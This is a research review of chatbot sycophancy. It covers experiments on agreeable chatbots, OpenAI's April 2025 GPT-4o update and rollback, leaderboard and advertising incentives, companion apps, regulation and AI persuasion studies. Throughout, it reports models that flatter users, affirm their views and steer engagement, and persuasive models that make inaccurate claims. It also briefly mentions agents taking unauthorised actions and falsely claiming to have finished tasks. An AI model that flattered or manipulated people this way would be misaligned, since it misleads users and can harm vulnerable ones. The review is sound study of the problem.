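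People nevertheless rated the agreeable replies 9 to 15% higher in quality. They trusted the chatbot more and were 13% more willing to come back to it. Neither the tone of the replies (warm or machine-like) nor their label (human or AI) changed how much they affected people's judgement, although people trusted the supposed human more. The 2026 version added the test of labels. An earlier preprint with the same title, by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), had only two experiments, with 1,604 people.

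None of the three experiments included a neutral chatbot. The researchers tried neutral replies and found that people often took them as agreement. The results therefore show that agreement and criticism have different effects, but we can't tell how much of the difference comes from agreement making people stubborn and how much from criticism making them humble. Nobody knew who had been in the wrong in the real conflicts, so some of the people who became less willing to apologise may have had nothing to apologise for.

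### Political opinions

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 3,285 people talked briefly with chatbots about politics. After talking to a sycophantic chatbot, people held more extreme views and were more certain of them. A disagreeable chatbot had the opposite effect on both. People regarded the sycophantic chatbot as unbiased and the disagreeable one as highly biased. People who talked to a sycophantic chatbot were also more likely to rate themselves above average in traits such as intelligence and empathy.

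*Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes two comparison groups in the first experiment, which was on gun control. One group talked to GPT-4o without special instructions, and a control group talked to a chatbot about owning cats and dogs. The second experiment repeated this with GPT-5 and with abortion, immigration and universal healthcare as topics. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), which later summarized the results, reports that the ordinary chatbots had no effect on political attitudes. The sycophantic effect came from chatbots that the researchers had told to validate people's views.

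The third experiment separated two parts of sycophancy by having some chatbots give facts that supported the user's side and others offer validation without facts. One-sided facts accounted for most of the increase in extremity and certainty, while validation accounted for people's enjoyment. This fits the model of the flatterer that never lies, since a chatbot can push someone towards an extreme view using only true statements. But the conversations were short, and the experiments can't show whether the new certainty lasted or affected how anyone voted.

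### Three weeks of agreeable advice

*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) followed people for longer. The study randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to discuss personal problems with an agreeable, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to use no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had twelve conversations over three weeks, on topics such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

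By the end, people in the agreeable group were almost as inclined to take personal problems to their chatbot as to close friends and family. They were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives than the neutral group (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent as much time with other people as before. The most likely explanation is that the chatbot raised their expectations. People in the neutral group felt better understood by the people in their lives than by their chatbot, by 0.56 points. In the agreeable group the gap was only 0.13 points, and this smaller gap statistically accounted for about 41% of the difference in satisfaction.

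A separate experiment with 592 people found a similar effect after one conversation. People who had just talked to an agreeable chatbot expected to need more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand the same problem. They were also more likely to feel they had already discussed it enough.

Several feared effects did not appear. People in the agreeable group were no less intellectually humble than those in the neutral group. They also did not rate themselves more favourably against the average person, although Rathje and colleagues' participants had done so. In an additional study of 1,099 people, one conversation with an agreeable chatbot did not make people blame the other person in a conflict more, or consider that person's perspective less, than one with a neutral chatbot did.

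The drop in satisfaction is small and comes from a measure the researchers had listed in advance as exploratory. They also chose topics where the user might be making a mistake, so that agreement would do harm, and everyday conversations with chatbots may carry less risk. Three weeks is long for an experiment but short compared with how long people use these products, so Ibrahim and colleagues can't tell whether the effect would grow, level off or fade.

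### Thirty decisions with and without a chatbot

The economists Conlon and Schwardmann tested whether sycophantic advice pushes people further in the direction they already favour. In March 2026 they gave 1,510 American adults ten decisions each, drawn from a set of 30. The tasks included dividing money with a stranger, investing in shares, estimating a tax bill and judging an economic policy. Most involved real money. They took the tasks from earlier research, so they could not choose ones that would produce a particular result.

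For each decision, participants first said which way they were leaning. They then either went straight to the decision or talked to a chatbot for about three minutes. Some conversations were with a baseline chatbot meant to resemble ChatGPT. In the others, the chatbot also had instructions to help people feel confident in the choice they were leaning toward. Each person went through all three conditions several times.

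In one decision, participants chose how much of $3 to send to a stranger, knowing that the money would double but had a 10% chance of getting lost. The experiment compares people who lean towards sending a lot with people who lean towards sending little. If flattery strengthens both leanings, the gap between the groups' average decisions should grow.

The baseline chatbot was clearly sycophantic. About 62% of the arguments it raised supported the user's leaning, and it agreed with and flattered people on average in each of the 30 tasks. Without a chatbot, the gap between the two groups was about 1.03 standard deviations (a measure of how spread out people's choices are). Yet the conversation reduced the gap by 0.22 standard deviations, or roughly a fifth, with both groups moving towards each other by similar amounts.

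The gap shrank in 25 of the 30 tasks, though the change was at least marginally significant in only ten. It grew by a marginally significant amount in only one task, pricing two bags of coffee. The effect was similar for moral and practical decisions, and for questions with and without a correct answer. The economists also surveyed 249 researchers, 82% of whom predicted that the chatbot would push people apart, although the survey had drawn their attention to sycophancy just before asking.

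The more sycophantic version raised the share of supporting arguments to 77%, and the convergence almost disappeared. The gap was 0.03 standard deviations smaller than without a chatbot, which is indistinguishable from no effect. The extra sycophancy therefore removed the chatbot's benefit but did not leave people further apart than deciding alone.

If the chatbot made people's decisions more random, that would also bring two groups closer together, and the three tasks with only two options show some sign of this. When Conlon and Schwardmann replaced those choices with people's stated certainty, the overall effect fell from about 0.21 to 0.13 standard deviations but remained significant. Randomness also can't explain why people became 0.12 standard deviations more accurate on questions with a correct answer.

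Conlon and Schwardmann think that people learn something useful from the chatbot and allow for its bias. Someone who expects flattery can treat mild agreement as a bad sign, as an experienced employer does with faint praise in a reference letter. In their theory, sycophancy that people expect does not drive them apart on average, but flattery beyond what they are used to does affect them. People who expect flattery resemble the warned user in Chandra and colleagues' model, and the theory fits the finding that people who used AI at least weekly moved further from their original leaning than people who used it less. However, the evidence for this explanation is mostly correlational, and the explanation fits poorly with Rathje and colleagues' finding that people considered sycophantic chatbots unbiased.

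Convergence is not always an improvement. There is no correct amount of money to send to a stranger, so two people who end up closer to agreement may have adopted the same chatbot's opinion. If so, the chatbot influenced both of them, even though it flattered each one.

### The same test on 102 other models

To see whether their baseline chatbot was typical, Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same 60 opening messages, two for each task, to 102 other models from 17 companies. The models ranged from older releases to Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it and, on average, agreed with and flattered users.

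The researchers found no upward trend in sycophancy. The first few models they tested were moderately less sycophantic than later ones, but since 2024 the share of supporting arguments has been roughly flat, with a statistically insignificant fall of 0.24 percentage points a year. About three-quarters of the models were less sycophantic than the baseline chatbot, and all were less sycophantic than the version with extra instructions. The developers included Meta, DeepSeek, Mistral and Alibaba as well as the frontier labs. Someone who switches developers to escape sycophancy will therefore probably still encounter it, though to a lesser or greater degree. A wider choice of capable models doesn't by itself give users a neutral default.

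This comparison covers only each model's first reply to messages about economic decisions. Models may differ more in a long conversation, where a user can push back repeatedly. The researchers also gave all 102 models their own standing instructions, so the results don't fully represent the apps that companies build around these models.

### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from what each study compared with an agreeable chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann found that, compared with deciding alone, using an ordinary chatbot brought people together, while using a more sycophantic version did no measurable harm on average. Without the group that decided alone, they would have found only that the more sycophantic chatbot left people 0.18 standard deviations further apart than the ordinary one, which would have looked like more evidence that flattery is harmful.

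Cheng and colleagues compared endorsement with criticism, a much larger contrast than the one between an ordinary chatbot and no chatbot. When Ibrahim and colleagues used a neutral chatbot as the comparison, agreement did not increase blame after one conversation. This suggests that part of the effect Cheng and colleagues found came from the critical chatbot, though it is not a failed replication, because the two studies asked different questions. The contrast between agreement and criticism is still relevant to a company deciding how its chatbot should respond, since it could choose either, but the comparison with no chatbot is more useful to someone deciding whether to consult one at all.

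The studies also measured different things. Conlon and Schwardmann found that a conversation can bring two people's decisions closer together while making each person more confident. Greater confidence is good if the decision has improved, but in the guessing game most people who became more confident were wrong.

The information available to the chatbot may matter just as much. A model that can read a tax table can help with a tax problem, however much it flatters the user. When a user describes an argument with a friend, the chatbot has only the user's account. In the guessing game, it controlled all the evidence the player saw. Agreement should do the most damage when the chatbot has little independent information or the user has no other source. This would explain why the guessing game and the tax problem gave opposite results, but no study has tested it directly.

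Personal stakes also differ. A savings task worth $2 matters little to most people's identity, and Conlon and Schwardmann say that sycophancy could be more harmful in politics or personal conflicts. Yet in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, the effects were smaller when people discussed their own conflicts than when they imagined somebody else's. People know far more about their own disputes and may have already made up their minds. The comparison is evidence against the idea that higher stakes always make flattery more powerful, but it doesn't show that personal stakes protect people, because the formats also differed.

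Most of the experiments also lasted minutes, while the most alarming reports involve weeks of intense conversation. A study of averages would probably miss rare disasters anyway. If sycophancy caused a serious delusion in one user out of 10,000, we would expect 0.15 cases among Conlon and Schwardmann's 1,510 participants, even if three minutes were long enough to produce one. Among a billion users, the same rate would mean 100,000 people. So a chatbot may benefit the average user while doing great harm to a small minority.

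### How much agreement people want

The experiments suggest that people's approval of a chatbot rises with its agreement up to a point, then levels off or falls slightly. Competition for users may therefore not give companies a reason to keep adding flattery.

| Experiment | Styles compared | What users preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Endorsing, critical | Endorsing |
| Rathje and colleagues | Sycophantic, disagreeable | Sycophantic |
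| Ibrahim and colleagues | Agreeable, neutral, challenging | Agreeable, chosen by 54.6% |
| Naveed and Fain | Accuracy first, default, mildly sycophantic, strongly sycophantic | Any of the last three over accuracy first |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Default, more sycophantic | Default, by a small margin |

In the third of these, 500 people tried all three styles without knowing which was which. Those who picked the agreeable chatbot mostly said it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. They were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

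Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested the widest range of styles. They gave GPT-5.4-mini four sets of instructions and measured how easily a persistent user could talk each version out of a correct answer. The version told to put accuracy first ended with the right answer 82% of the time, compared with 60% for the default and 9% for the strongly sycophantic version. They then had 200 people discuss topics such as a four-day working week with one of the four versions. On a five-point scale, satisfaction averaged 4.4 with the default and 3.8 with the accuracy-first version. The two sycophantic versions scored no higher than the default.

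People changed their opinions in roughly 37% of discussions, at about the same rate with all four chatbots. The accuracy-first chatbot made people less confident in 14% of its discussions, compared with 4% for the default. In a second experiment, 198 people used the chatbots to improve emails they had written, and the quality of the final emails did not differ measurably between chatbots. With about 50 people per version, the experiments could easily have missed modest effects.

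Conlon and Schwardmann's participants liked the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less. They rated it 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable on five-point scales. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot again, a marginally significant difference. Replacing GPT-4o with the newer GPT-5.2 had a larger effect, raising the share who wanted the same chatbot again by more than five percentage points. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already be close to the level of agreement that users like best.

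That would explain why people can prefer an agreeable chatbot to a critical one without wanting more flattery than they already get. It also means that a company might lose some goodwill by making its chatbot less agreeable by default, even if it would gain none by making it more agreeable. But these preferences all come from short trials, and after a year people might tire of flattery or come to depend on it.

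A company might be able to keep what people enjoy about agreeable chatbots and remove what misleads them. Rathje and colleagues traced enjoyment to validation, and extreme views to one-sided facts. Conlon and Schwardmann likewise found that the balance of arguments predicted people's decisions better than flattery did. A chatbot could tell the woman with the café that her excitement makes sense and still give her the figures on rent. But Naveed and Fain told their accuracy-first chatbot to be respectful and helpful, and people still rated it the least respectful of the four. The researchers can't tell whether people disliked its tone or disliked hearing that they might be wrong.

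## Competition for users and agreeable products

Chatbot companies can learn how much people enjoy agreement without running experiments, because users rate replies every day and either return or leave. These signals can lead a model to flatter people without anyone at the company deciding that it should, as happened at OpenAI in April 2025.

### How ratings and return visits shape a model

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that during reinforcement learning, a reply's score combines several reward signals, such as whether it is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The company decides how much each signal counts.

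Take the woman who wants to open a café. Suppose that one signal rates the quality of advice from 0 to 1 and another predicts, on the same scale, whether she will press the thumbs-up button. A frank reply gets 0.9 for quality and 0.6 for approval, while a flattering one gets 0.7 and 0.9. If approval has a weight of w and quality has the rest:

frank reply = 0.9(1 − w) + 0.6w = 0.9 − 0.3w

flattering reply = 0.7(1 − w) + 0.9w = 0.7 + 0.2w

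The totals are equal when w is 0.4. Training favours frankness when w is lower and flattery when it is higher, so a small change in w can reverse the direction of training even though both signals still measure the same things.

Return visits can affect which version of a model a company releases, even if they were never a reward signal. A company trains several versions and tries the most promising ones on small groups of users, a method called A/B testing. If it then releases the version that people come back to most, it may well pick an agreeable one. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that OpenAI began tracking its audience in early 2023, which was controversial inside the company. By April 2025, the share of users who returned each day or week had become an important measure of success. OpenAI says people return to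 a chatbot they find useful. That is often true, but a company can't tell from return visits alone whether the chatbot solved a tax problem or praised a bad plan.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was then ChatGPT's default model. The April update combined several changes meant to make better use of users' feedback, the chatbot's memory and newer data. One added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The company called this an early assessment and didn't disclose how heavily it weighted each signal, so outsiders can't tell how much of the increase in sycophancy came from the ratings.

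The model did well on OpenAI's fixed sets of questions, and the users who tried it in A/B tests liked it. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that these users were also more likely to come back daily. The main warning came from staff who chatted with the model before release and thought it seemed slightly off. OpenAI writes that these testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, but three employees told the reporters that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a channel to discuss it. OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

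OpenAI gave more weight to favourable numbers than to the impressions of a few experts, and it finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. Users soon complained of absurd praise. When one jokingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

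OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That would help with flattery that people enjoy once and later regret, but less with dependence on a chatbot, because dependent users may report being satisfied for months.

The rollback did not remove the problem either. OpenAI restored its March version, which was among the recent versions that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had publicly called "too sycophant-y". OpenAI kept it because it was better at maths, science and coding than earlier versions. Users got the flattery along with the better coding because both came from the same model weights.

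In *AI Chatbots and Trust*, Schneier argues that sycophancy is a corporate design decision, not an inherent property of the technology. OpenAI's record supports the narrower claim that the company chose to reward approval, had no test for the sycophancy likely to result, and overruled the people who noticed something wrong. Nobody seems to have set out to build a sycophantic model.

### Users who wanted the old model back

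OpenAI used the same training method to reduce sycophancy in GPT-5, scoring how sycophantic the model's replies were in realistic conversations and using the score as a reward signal. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the default model scored 0.052 for sycophancy on a fixed test, compared with 0.145 for GPT-4o. In early tests with real users, sycophantic replies became 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users. These are the company's own measurements, but they suggest that a developer can greatly reduce sycophancy if it chooses to train against it.

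OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and gave most users no way to go back. Many protested, and within days the company restored GPT-4o for paying customers. Altman wrote that people's attachment to particular models felt "different and stronger" than their attachment to earlier technology, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*.

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 posts from the first days of the #Keep4o protest. About 27% expressed an emotional attachment to GPT-4o, and 13% described depending on it for work or other practical tasks. Some people who had built their working methods around the model were angry that OpenAI had taken it away without giving them a choice.

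OpenAI soon made GPT-5 friendlier. *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes the company's announcement that the chatbot would add small touches such as "Good question" and that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. Separating warmth from agreement makes sense, since one-sided facts did more than validation to make people's views extreme in the experiments.

In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% before the end of the year. This is the clearest evidence in the record that competition can push a company towards a more agreeable product, though it doesn't show that sycophancy rose afterwards.

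OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT two weeks later. It said newer models now offered more warmth and more control over tone, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure understates demand, because free users had not been able to choose the model since August. If one user in twelve paid, as in OpenAI's figures for December 2026, 0.1% of all users would be about 1.2% of those who could choose it. Small (2026) reports that more than 21,000 people signed a petition to save the model.

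Few of the #Keep4o protesters seemed to see another company's chatbot as a solution. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) used a language model to sort 61,846 #Keep4o posts from August 2025 to March 2026 by subject. In 28% of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, the reason was that nothing else was equivalent. Only 2.3% of all the posts with clear content were mainly about alternatives. The posts came from 6,270 accounts that had chosen to join a campaign, so they are weak evidence about ordinary users, but having many competing chatbots did not make it easy for these people to leave.

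### Leaderboards that rewarded tone

Public rankings can also encourage developers to please people quickly. Voters on Arena, formerly LM Arena, compare two replies but don't have to check whether either is correct.

In April 2025, Meta promoted its new Llama 4 with a very high Arena rating. The rating came from an experimental version that differed from the one whose weights Meta published. Willison (2025) quotes Arena's statement that Meta should have made clear it had customised the model "to optimize for human preference". When Arena tested the published weights, they ranked below several older models.

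Arena then measured how much tone affected the votes. Very positive replies beat neutral ones 64% of the time. A model that beat another at that rate would rank about 100 Elo points higher. Very negative replies also beat neutral ones, probably because some people had asked the chatbot to insult them. After Arena adjusted for tone, emojis and formatting, the experimental Llama 4 fell in the ranking and the more restrained Claude 3.7 rose. An earlier Arena analysis had found similar shifts after adjusting for length and formatting. The tone comparison is observational, so cheerful replies may also have been better in other ways, and it measured cheerfulness rather than sycophancy.

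Developers could also test many versions privately and reveal only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) identified 27 private versions that Meta had tested before releasing Llama 4. This practice can raise the published rating through luck alone. If 27 equally good models each had a random error of around 10 points in their ratings, the highest-rated one would appear about 20 points better than it was.

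In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena promised improvements but defended early testing, saying it is "a positive thing" when the data help models suit millions of people's preferences. This defence is fair only if people prefer clear explanations to hearing that they are right.

As of April 2026, the rules described in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* still let developers test several versions of a model privately. However, a model that appears on the leaderboard before its public release must be identical to the released version, and its score stays preliminary until enough new votes come in. These votes correct for a score that was high by chance, but a model can still gain an advantage from a pleasing tone.

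Arena has also started to measure more than votes. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, it launched a ranking of AI agents in June 2026 that uses signs such as whether people download the finished files or have to try again. In October it added an index of failures such as unauthorised actions and false claims to have finished a task. These measures reduce the advantage of flattery for agents that write software, but they do little for someone asking about a quarrel with her sister, because that conversation doesn't produce a file to download.

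### Advertising

Advertising gives companies a stronger reason than subscriptions do to keep people talking. Suppose a conversation costs one cent to run and the advertisements beside it earn three cents. Ten extra conversations with a free user then make the company a profit of 20 cents, while ten with a subscriber cost it ten cents unless they make her more likely to renew.

Schneier's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* describes how quickly advertising spread through AI products. Perplexity began experimenting with it in 2024, Microsoft added it to Copilot a few months later, and Google and Amazon have also put it into AI products. On 16 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would test advertisements in the free version of ChatGPT. It promised to label them, to keep them separate from the answers and not to optimise for time spent in the app. OpenAI could keep the last promise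 and still optimise for daily visits, the measure in Turley's October goal.

Schneier worries most about paid influence over a chatbot's answers. A chatbot could recommend an airline because the airline pays for every mention, and users would find this much harder to notice than a banner ad. Sycophancy biases advice towards what the user already thinks, while sponsorship biases it towards what someone else wants them to think. A company that did both could use the trust it earned by agreeing with users to sell them a sponsor's product.

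Competition may limit advertising in chatbots if customers care about it. In February 2026, Anthropic promised to keep Claude free of advertising and ran commercials mocking chatbots that slip products into personal advice. Such a promise is easier for a company that earns most of its money from businesses than for one with a billion users who mostly pay nothing.

### Companion products

Companion apps sell a relationship with a chatbot, so their business depends even more directly on people coming back. Replika, one of the first, ran on an OpenAI model in 2020. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that many users fell in love with their companions and some were distraught when the app began charging for erotic messages. OpenAI's staff argued over whether to allow such uses. The two companies eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI prohibited developers from using its models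 for adult content.

OpenAI could impose that rule because it controlled access to the model. The publisher of an open-weight model could not have switched off an app that ignored the rule.

Chai, another companion app, made a chatbot based on the small open-weight model GPT-J more engaging without using a frontier model or changing the chatbot's own weights. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine et al., 2023) describes training a second model on past conversations to predict which replies would keep people talking. The chatbot wrote several possible replies, and the app showed the user the reply that the second model scored highest. In A/B tests on groups of 10,000 new users, this made conversations up to 70% longer and raised retention by more than 30%. The researchers optimised for engagement rather than agreement, but their method would favour flattery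 wherever flattery keeps people talking.

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, reports that some people used GPT-4o, which was still available to developers, to train substitute companions on their own computers. They were distilling the model's personality rather than a skill. If this works, they no longer have to worry about their companion being retired, but nobody can correct the copy when it encourages a delusion.

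Agreeable companions may also help some people. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, studied about 3,600 Reddit threads and found that people dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation often sought affirming replies. But these may be the people at greatest risk. When OpenAI and MIT followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have made them lonelier, or lonely people may have used it more.

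### Lawsuits and new rules

In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT for weeks before his death, sued OpenAI. The OECD's *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits After GPT-4o AI Companion Linked to Mental Health Harms* (2026) counts eight lawsuits over GPT-4o's affirming replies by the time OpenAI retired the model, and says the lawsuits prompted the retirement. OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention them. Courts will have to decide whether the chatbot's design caused the harm, which is difficult when the user was already unwell.

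Governments responded mainly to the risks for children and people in crisis.

| Response | Date | Main content |
|---|---|---|
| US Federal Trade Commission | September 2025 | Ordered seven companies to explain how their companion chatbots affect children and how they make money from engagement |
| New York law | In force November 2025 | Makes companion services respond to signs of suicidal thoughts and remind users every three hours that they are talking to a machine |
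| Letter from dozens of US state attorneys general | December 2025 | Told AI companies to add safeguards against sycophantic and delusional replies |
| Chinese draft rules | December 2025 | Would stop developers of human-like chatbots from making dependence a design goal |
| California's SB 243 | In force January 2026 | Requires disclosure and a suicide-prevention protocol, adds protections for minors and lets injured users sue |

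The American laws barely regulate how companies train their models. An early version of California's bill would have restricted features that encourage excessive engagement, but legislators removed that part. A company can therefore give every required reminder and still choose the version of its model that brings people back most often. The Chinese draft addresses such choices more directly, though a regulator would struggle to prove what a developer intended.

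These rules apply mostly to whoever operates the service. They work for a companion app built on downloaded weights, as long as they can be enforced against its operator. When someone runs a companion at home, the user is the only operator.

### Two economic theories of slanted news

Economists studied a similar question about newspapers long before chatbots, asking whether readers with more papers to choose from get more accurate news or more of what they want to hear.

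In *The Market for News* (2005), Mullainathan and Shleifer assume that readers dislike slanted reporting but enjoy having their beliefs confirmed. Let d be what the facts indicate, b what the reader believes and s the slant that the paper adds. The reader's dissatisfaction is:

χs² + φ(d + s − b)²

Here χ measures dislike of slant and φ the taste for confirmation. The slant that pleases the reader most is:

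s = φ(b − d)/(χ + φ)

Suppose the café has a 30% chance of success based on the facts, but its would-be owner believes the chance is 70%. If χ and φ are equal, the most pleasing slant is 20 percentage points, so she hears that her chance is 50%.

When all readers share the same belief, two competing newspapers slant the news exactly as much as a monopoly would, and competition only lowers the price. When readers disagree, a monopoly that wants to sell to everyone aims for the middle, while two competitors slant towards opposite sides. If beliefs are evenly spread, both competitors aim at positions more extreme than those of the most extreme readers. A conscientious reader can still get a balanced picture by reading both.

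Gentzkow and Shapiro reach a more hopeful conclusion in *Media Bias and Reputation* (2006). In their model, readers want only the truth but can't observe how good a source is, so they judge it partly by whether it says what they already find plausible. Suppose the woman now gives her café a 60% chance of success. She thinks a chatbot is equally likely to be an expert that is always right or an ordinary model that is right 80% of the time. She becomes 52% sure that it is an expert if it encourages her, but only 48% sure if it discourages her. An ordinary chatbot that expects the café to fail can therefore protect its reputation by encouraging her.

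This changes if she may later learn the truth, since one mistake would prove that the chatbot was no expert. With these numbers, honesty is better for its reputation if the truth is more than 14% likely to come out. Competitors can raise that chance. If each rival independently has a 10% chance of exposing a mistake, it takes two rivals, with a combined chance of 19%, to make honesty the better choice.

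### Would more open-weight competitors mean less flattery?

Both theories are about news, so they are only a guide to what to expect from chatbots. An important difference is that a newspaper prints the same edition for everyone, while a chatbot can slant each reply towards the person reading it. A single company can therefore already please both optimists and pessimists. In Mullainathan and Shleifer's terms, each user becomes a market in which all readers agree, so new competitors would lower prices without changing how much chatbots flatter their users.

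Software development is closer to the conditions Gentzkow and Shapiro describe. If a model praises a programmer's faulty code, the program still fails, often within minutes. The programmer can then try the same task on an open-weight model and easily switch to it. Models on OpenRouter turn over faster in programming than in health, which fits this explanation, although better coding models may simply have come out more often. Competition from open-weight models should therefore make flattery less profitable in paid work whose results customers can check.

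Private conversations provide much less feedback. The woman may not learn for a year whether her café will survive, and she will never learn what would have happened if she had kept her job. Someone who leaves a partner on a chatbot's advice can't find out how staying would have gone. When users can't compare outcomes, easy switching makes companies respond to how a conversation feels. Users who are tired of praise can leave more easily, but those who miss it can just as easily find a company that still offers it.

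People can still get some feedback by consulting competing chatbots. Noshin and colleagues found Reddit users who detected ChatGPT's flattery by giving the same prompt to Claude or Gemini, which criticised what ChatGPT had praised. Others pretended to be a different person and asked again. The second method is probably safer, because Conlon and Schwardmann found that all the models they tested favoured the user's side, so two chatbots may agree with a user because they share that bias. Open-weight models distilled from the same closed model may also share its habits, in which case adding more of them would expose fewer mistakes than the 10% example suggests.

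Cheap open-weight models also make it practical to serve small audiences. A start-up that can't train its own model can still offer a blunt adviser for people who want criticism, or a devoted companion for people who would rather avoid it. Both products would give users more choice, but the companion has the better business case if its users return every day and the adviser's users leave once they have their advice.

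## Experiments on persuasion

A flattering chatbot reinforces what people already think, but a campaign or a company may want to change their minds. Experiments since 2025 suggest that a model's ability to do this depends more on its post-training and instructions than on its size, and that getting people to listen is harder than building a persuasive model. Size matters politically because the few labs that own the largest models would have a great advantage if only those models could persuade well.

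### Measuring a change of mind

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) describes three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. The researchers used 19 models, from a Qwen model with half a billion weights to GPT-4.5 and Grok 3. They instructed the models to persuade participants to take particular positions on 707 political issues.

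People rated their agreement with the position before and after the conversation, on three questions scored from 0 to 100. The persuasive effect is the difference in average final rating between people who had the conversation and a control group who didn't. An effect of ten points is therefore a difference in averages, not the percentage of people who changed sides. It could mean that everyone moved by ten points, or that a fifth of people moved by fifty and the rest didn't move.

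Participants had to take only two turns to earn their fee, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. Talking to GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written.

| Change | Effect on persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much training computation, all models | +1.6 |
| Ten times as much training computation, models with identical post-training | +1.8 |
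| GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.5 |
| Post-training for persuasion, open-weight Llama models | +2.3 |
| Post-training for persuasion, closed models | +0.6 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence | +2.3 |
| Giving the model information about the user | +0.4 |

The two versions of GPT-4o are thought to be the same size, so the 3.5-point difference between them probably comes from post-training. That difference is larger than the trend predicts for a hundredfold increase in computation. The newer version also beat GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which are probably much larger. Among models that had their developers' own post-training, size had no clear effect.

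These figures imply that a follower a few months behind the leader would be only slightly less persuasive. At 1.6 points per tenfold increase in effective compute, a follower with 41% of the leader's effective compute, as in the earlier example of a four-month lag, would be about 0.6 points less persuasive. That is small compared with the difference between two versions of GPT-4o.

### How small a persuasive model can be

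Llama 3.1 8B is an open-weight model with eight billion weights that can run on a good laptop. Post-training for persuasion raised its effect from about six points to nine, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Llama's largest version, with 405 billion weights, took about fifty times as much computation to train. At 1.8 points per tenfold increase in computation, a fiftyfold increase would add 3.1 points, about as much as the small model gained from post-training.

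AISI's *How do AI models persuade?*, a summary by the institute where several of the researchers work, presents this as a small open-source model matching much larger frontier models. But at every turn, a second model chose the most promising of the small model's draft replies. The researchers had made this second model by fine-tuning GPT-4o on more than 56,000 conversations with real people. Someone with only a laptop could not have reproduced the system, because it also required the data and a capable model to choose the replies. An open-weight model might now be good enough to do the choosing.

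Some evidence suggests that a small model can improve without such a helper. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) had 835 people read short texts on ten political issues. Texts from a version of the same eight-billion-weight Llama with extra training for persuasion changed attitudes by 0.3 standard deviations more than texts from the version without it. GPT-4's texts changed attitudes no more than neutral text did. But GPT-4 is an old model, and reading a text is less persuasive than having a conversation, so the study is weak evidence of how small models compare with current frontier ones.

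### More claims and less accuracy

The models were most persuasive when they gave people a lot of information. Models told to use facts and evidence shifted people's views by 10.6 points on average, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Storytelling and appeals to the user's moral values worked less well. Across the instructions, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 more points of persuasion.

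Experiments on conspiracy theories support the same conclusion. In *Just the Facts* (2026), a chatbot with relevant facts and counterarguments but no instructions to persuade still reduced belief by about 12 points. The researchers tested several other changes to the conversation, and only removing the facts left them unsure whether at least half of the effect would remain.

The models' claims were often wrong. Hackenburg and colleagues rated 81% of them as accurate overall. For the newer GPT-4o, the share was only 62% when it was instructed to use facts, compared with 78% under other instructions. The most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions had an effect of 15.9 points, and about 30% of their claims were inaccurate.

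False claims don't seem to make a model more persuasive. When the researchers told the largest Llama to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. AISI suggests that a model trying to produce as many claims as possible eventually runs out of reliable ones. Even so, audiences may not reward honest persuaders for their accuracy.

Small models may be less accurate as well as less persuasive. Among the models with identical post-training, accuracy rose with size. But frontier models were not always more accurate than small ones. In one experiment, over 30% of GPT-4.5's claims were inaccurate, about the same share as for Llama 3.1 8B.

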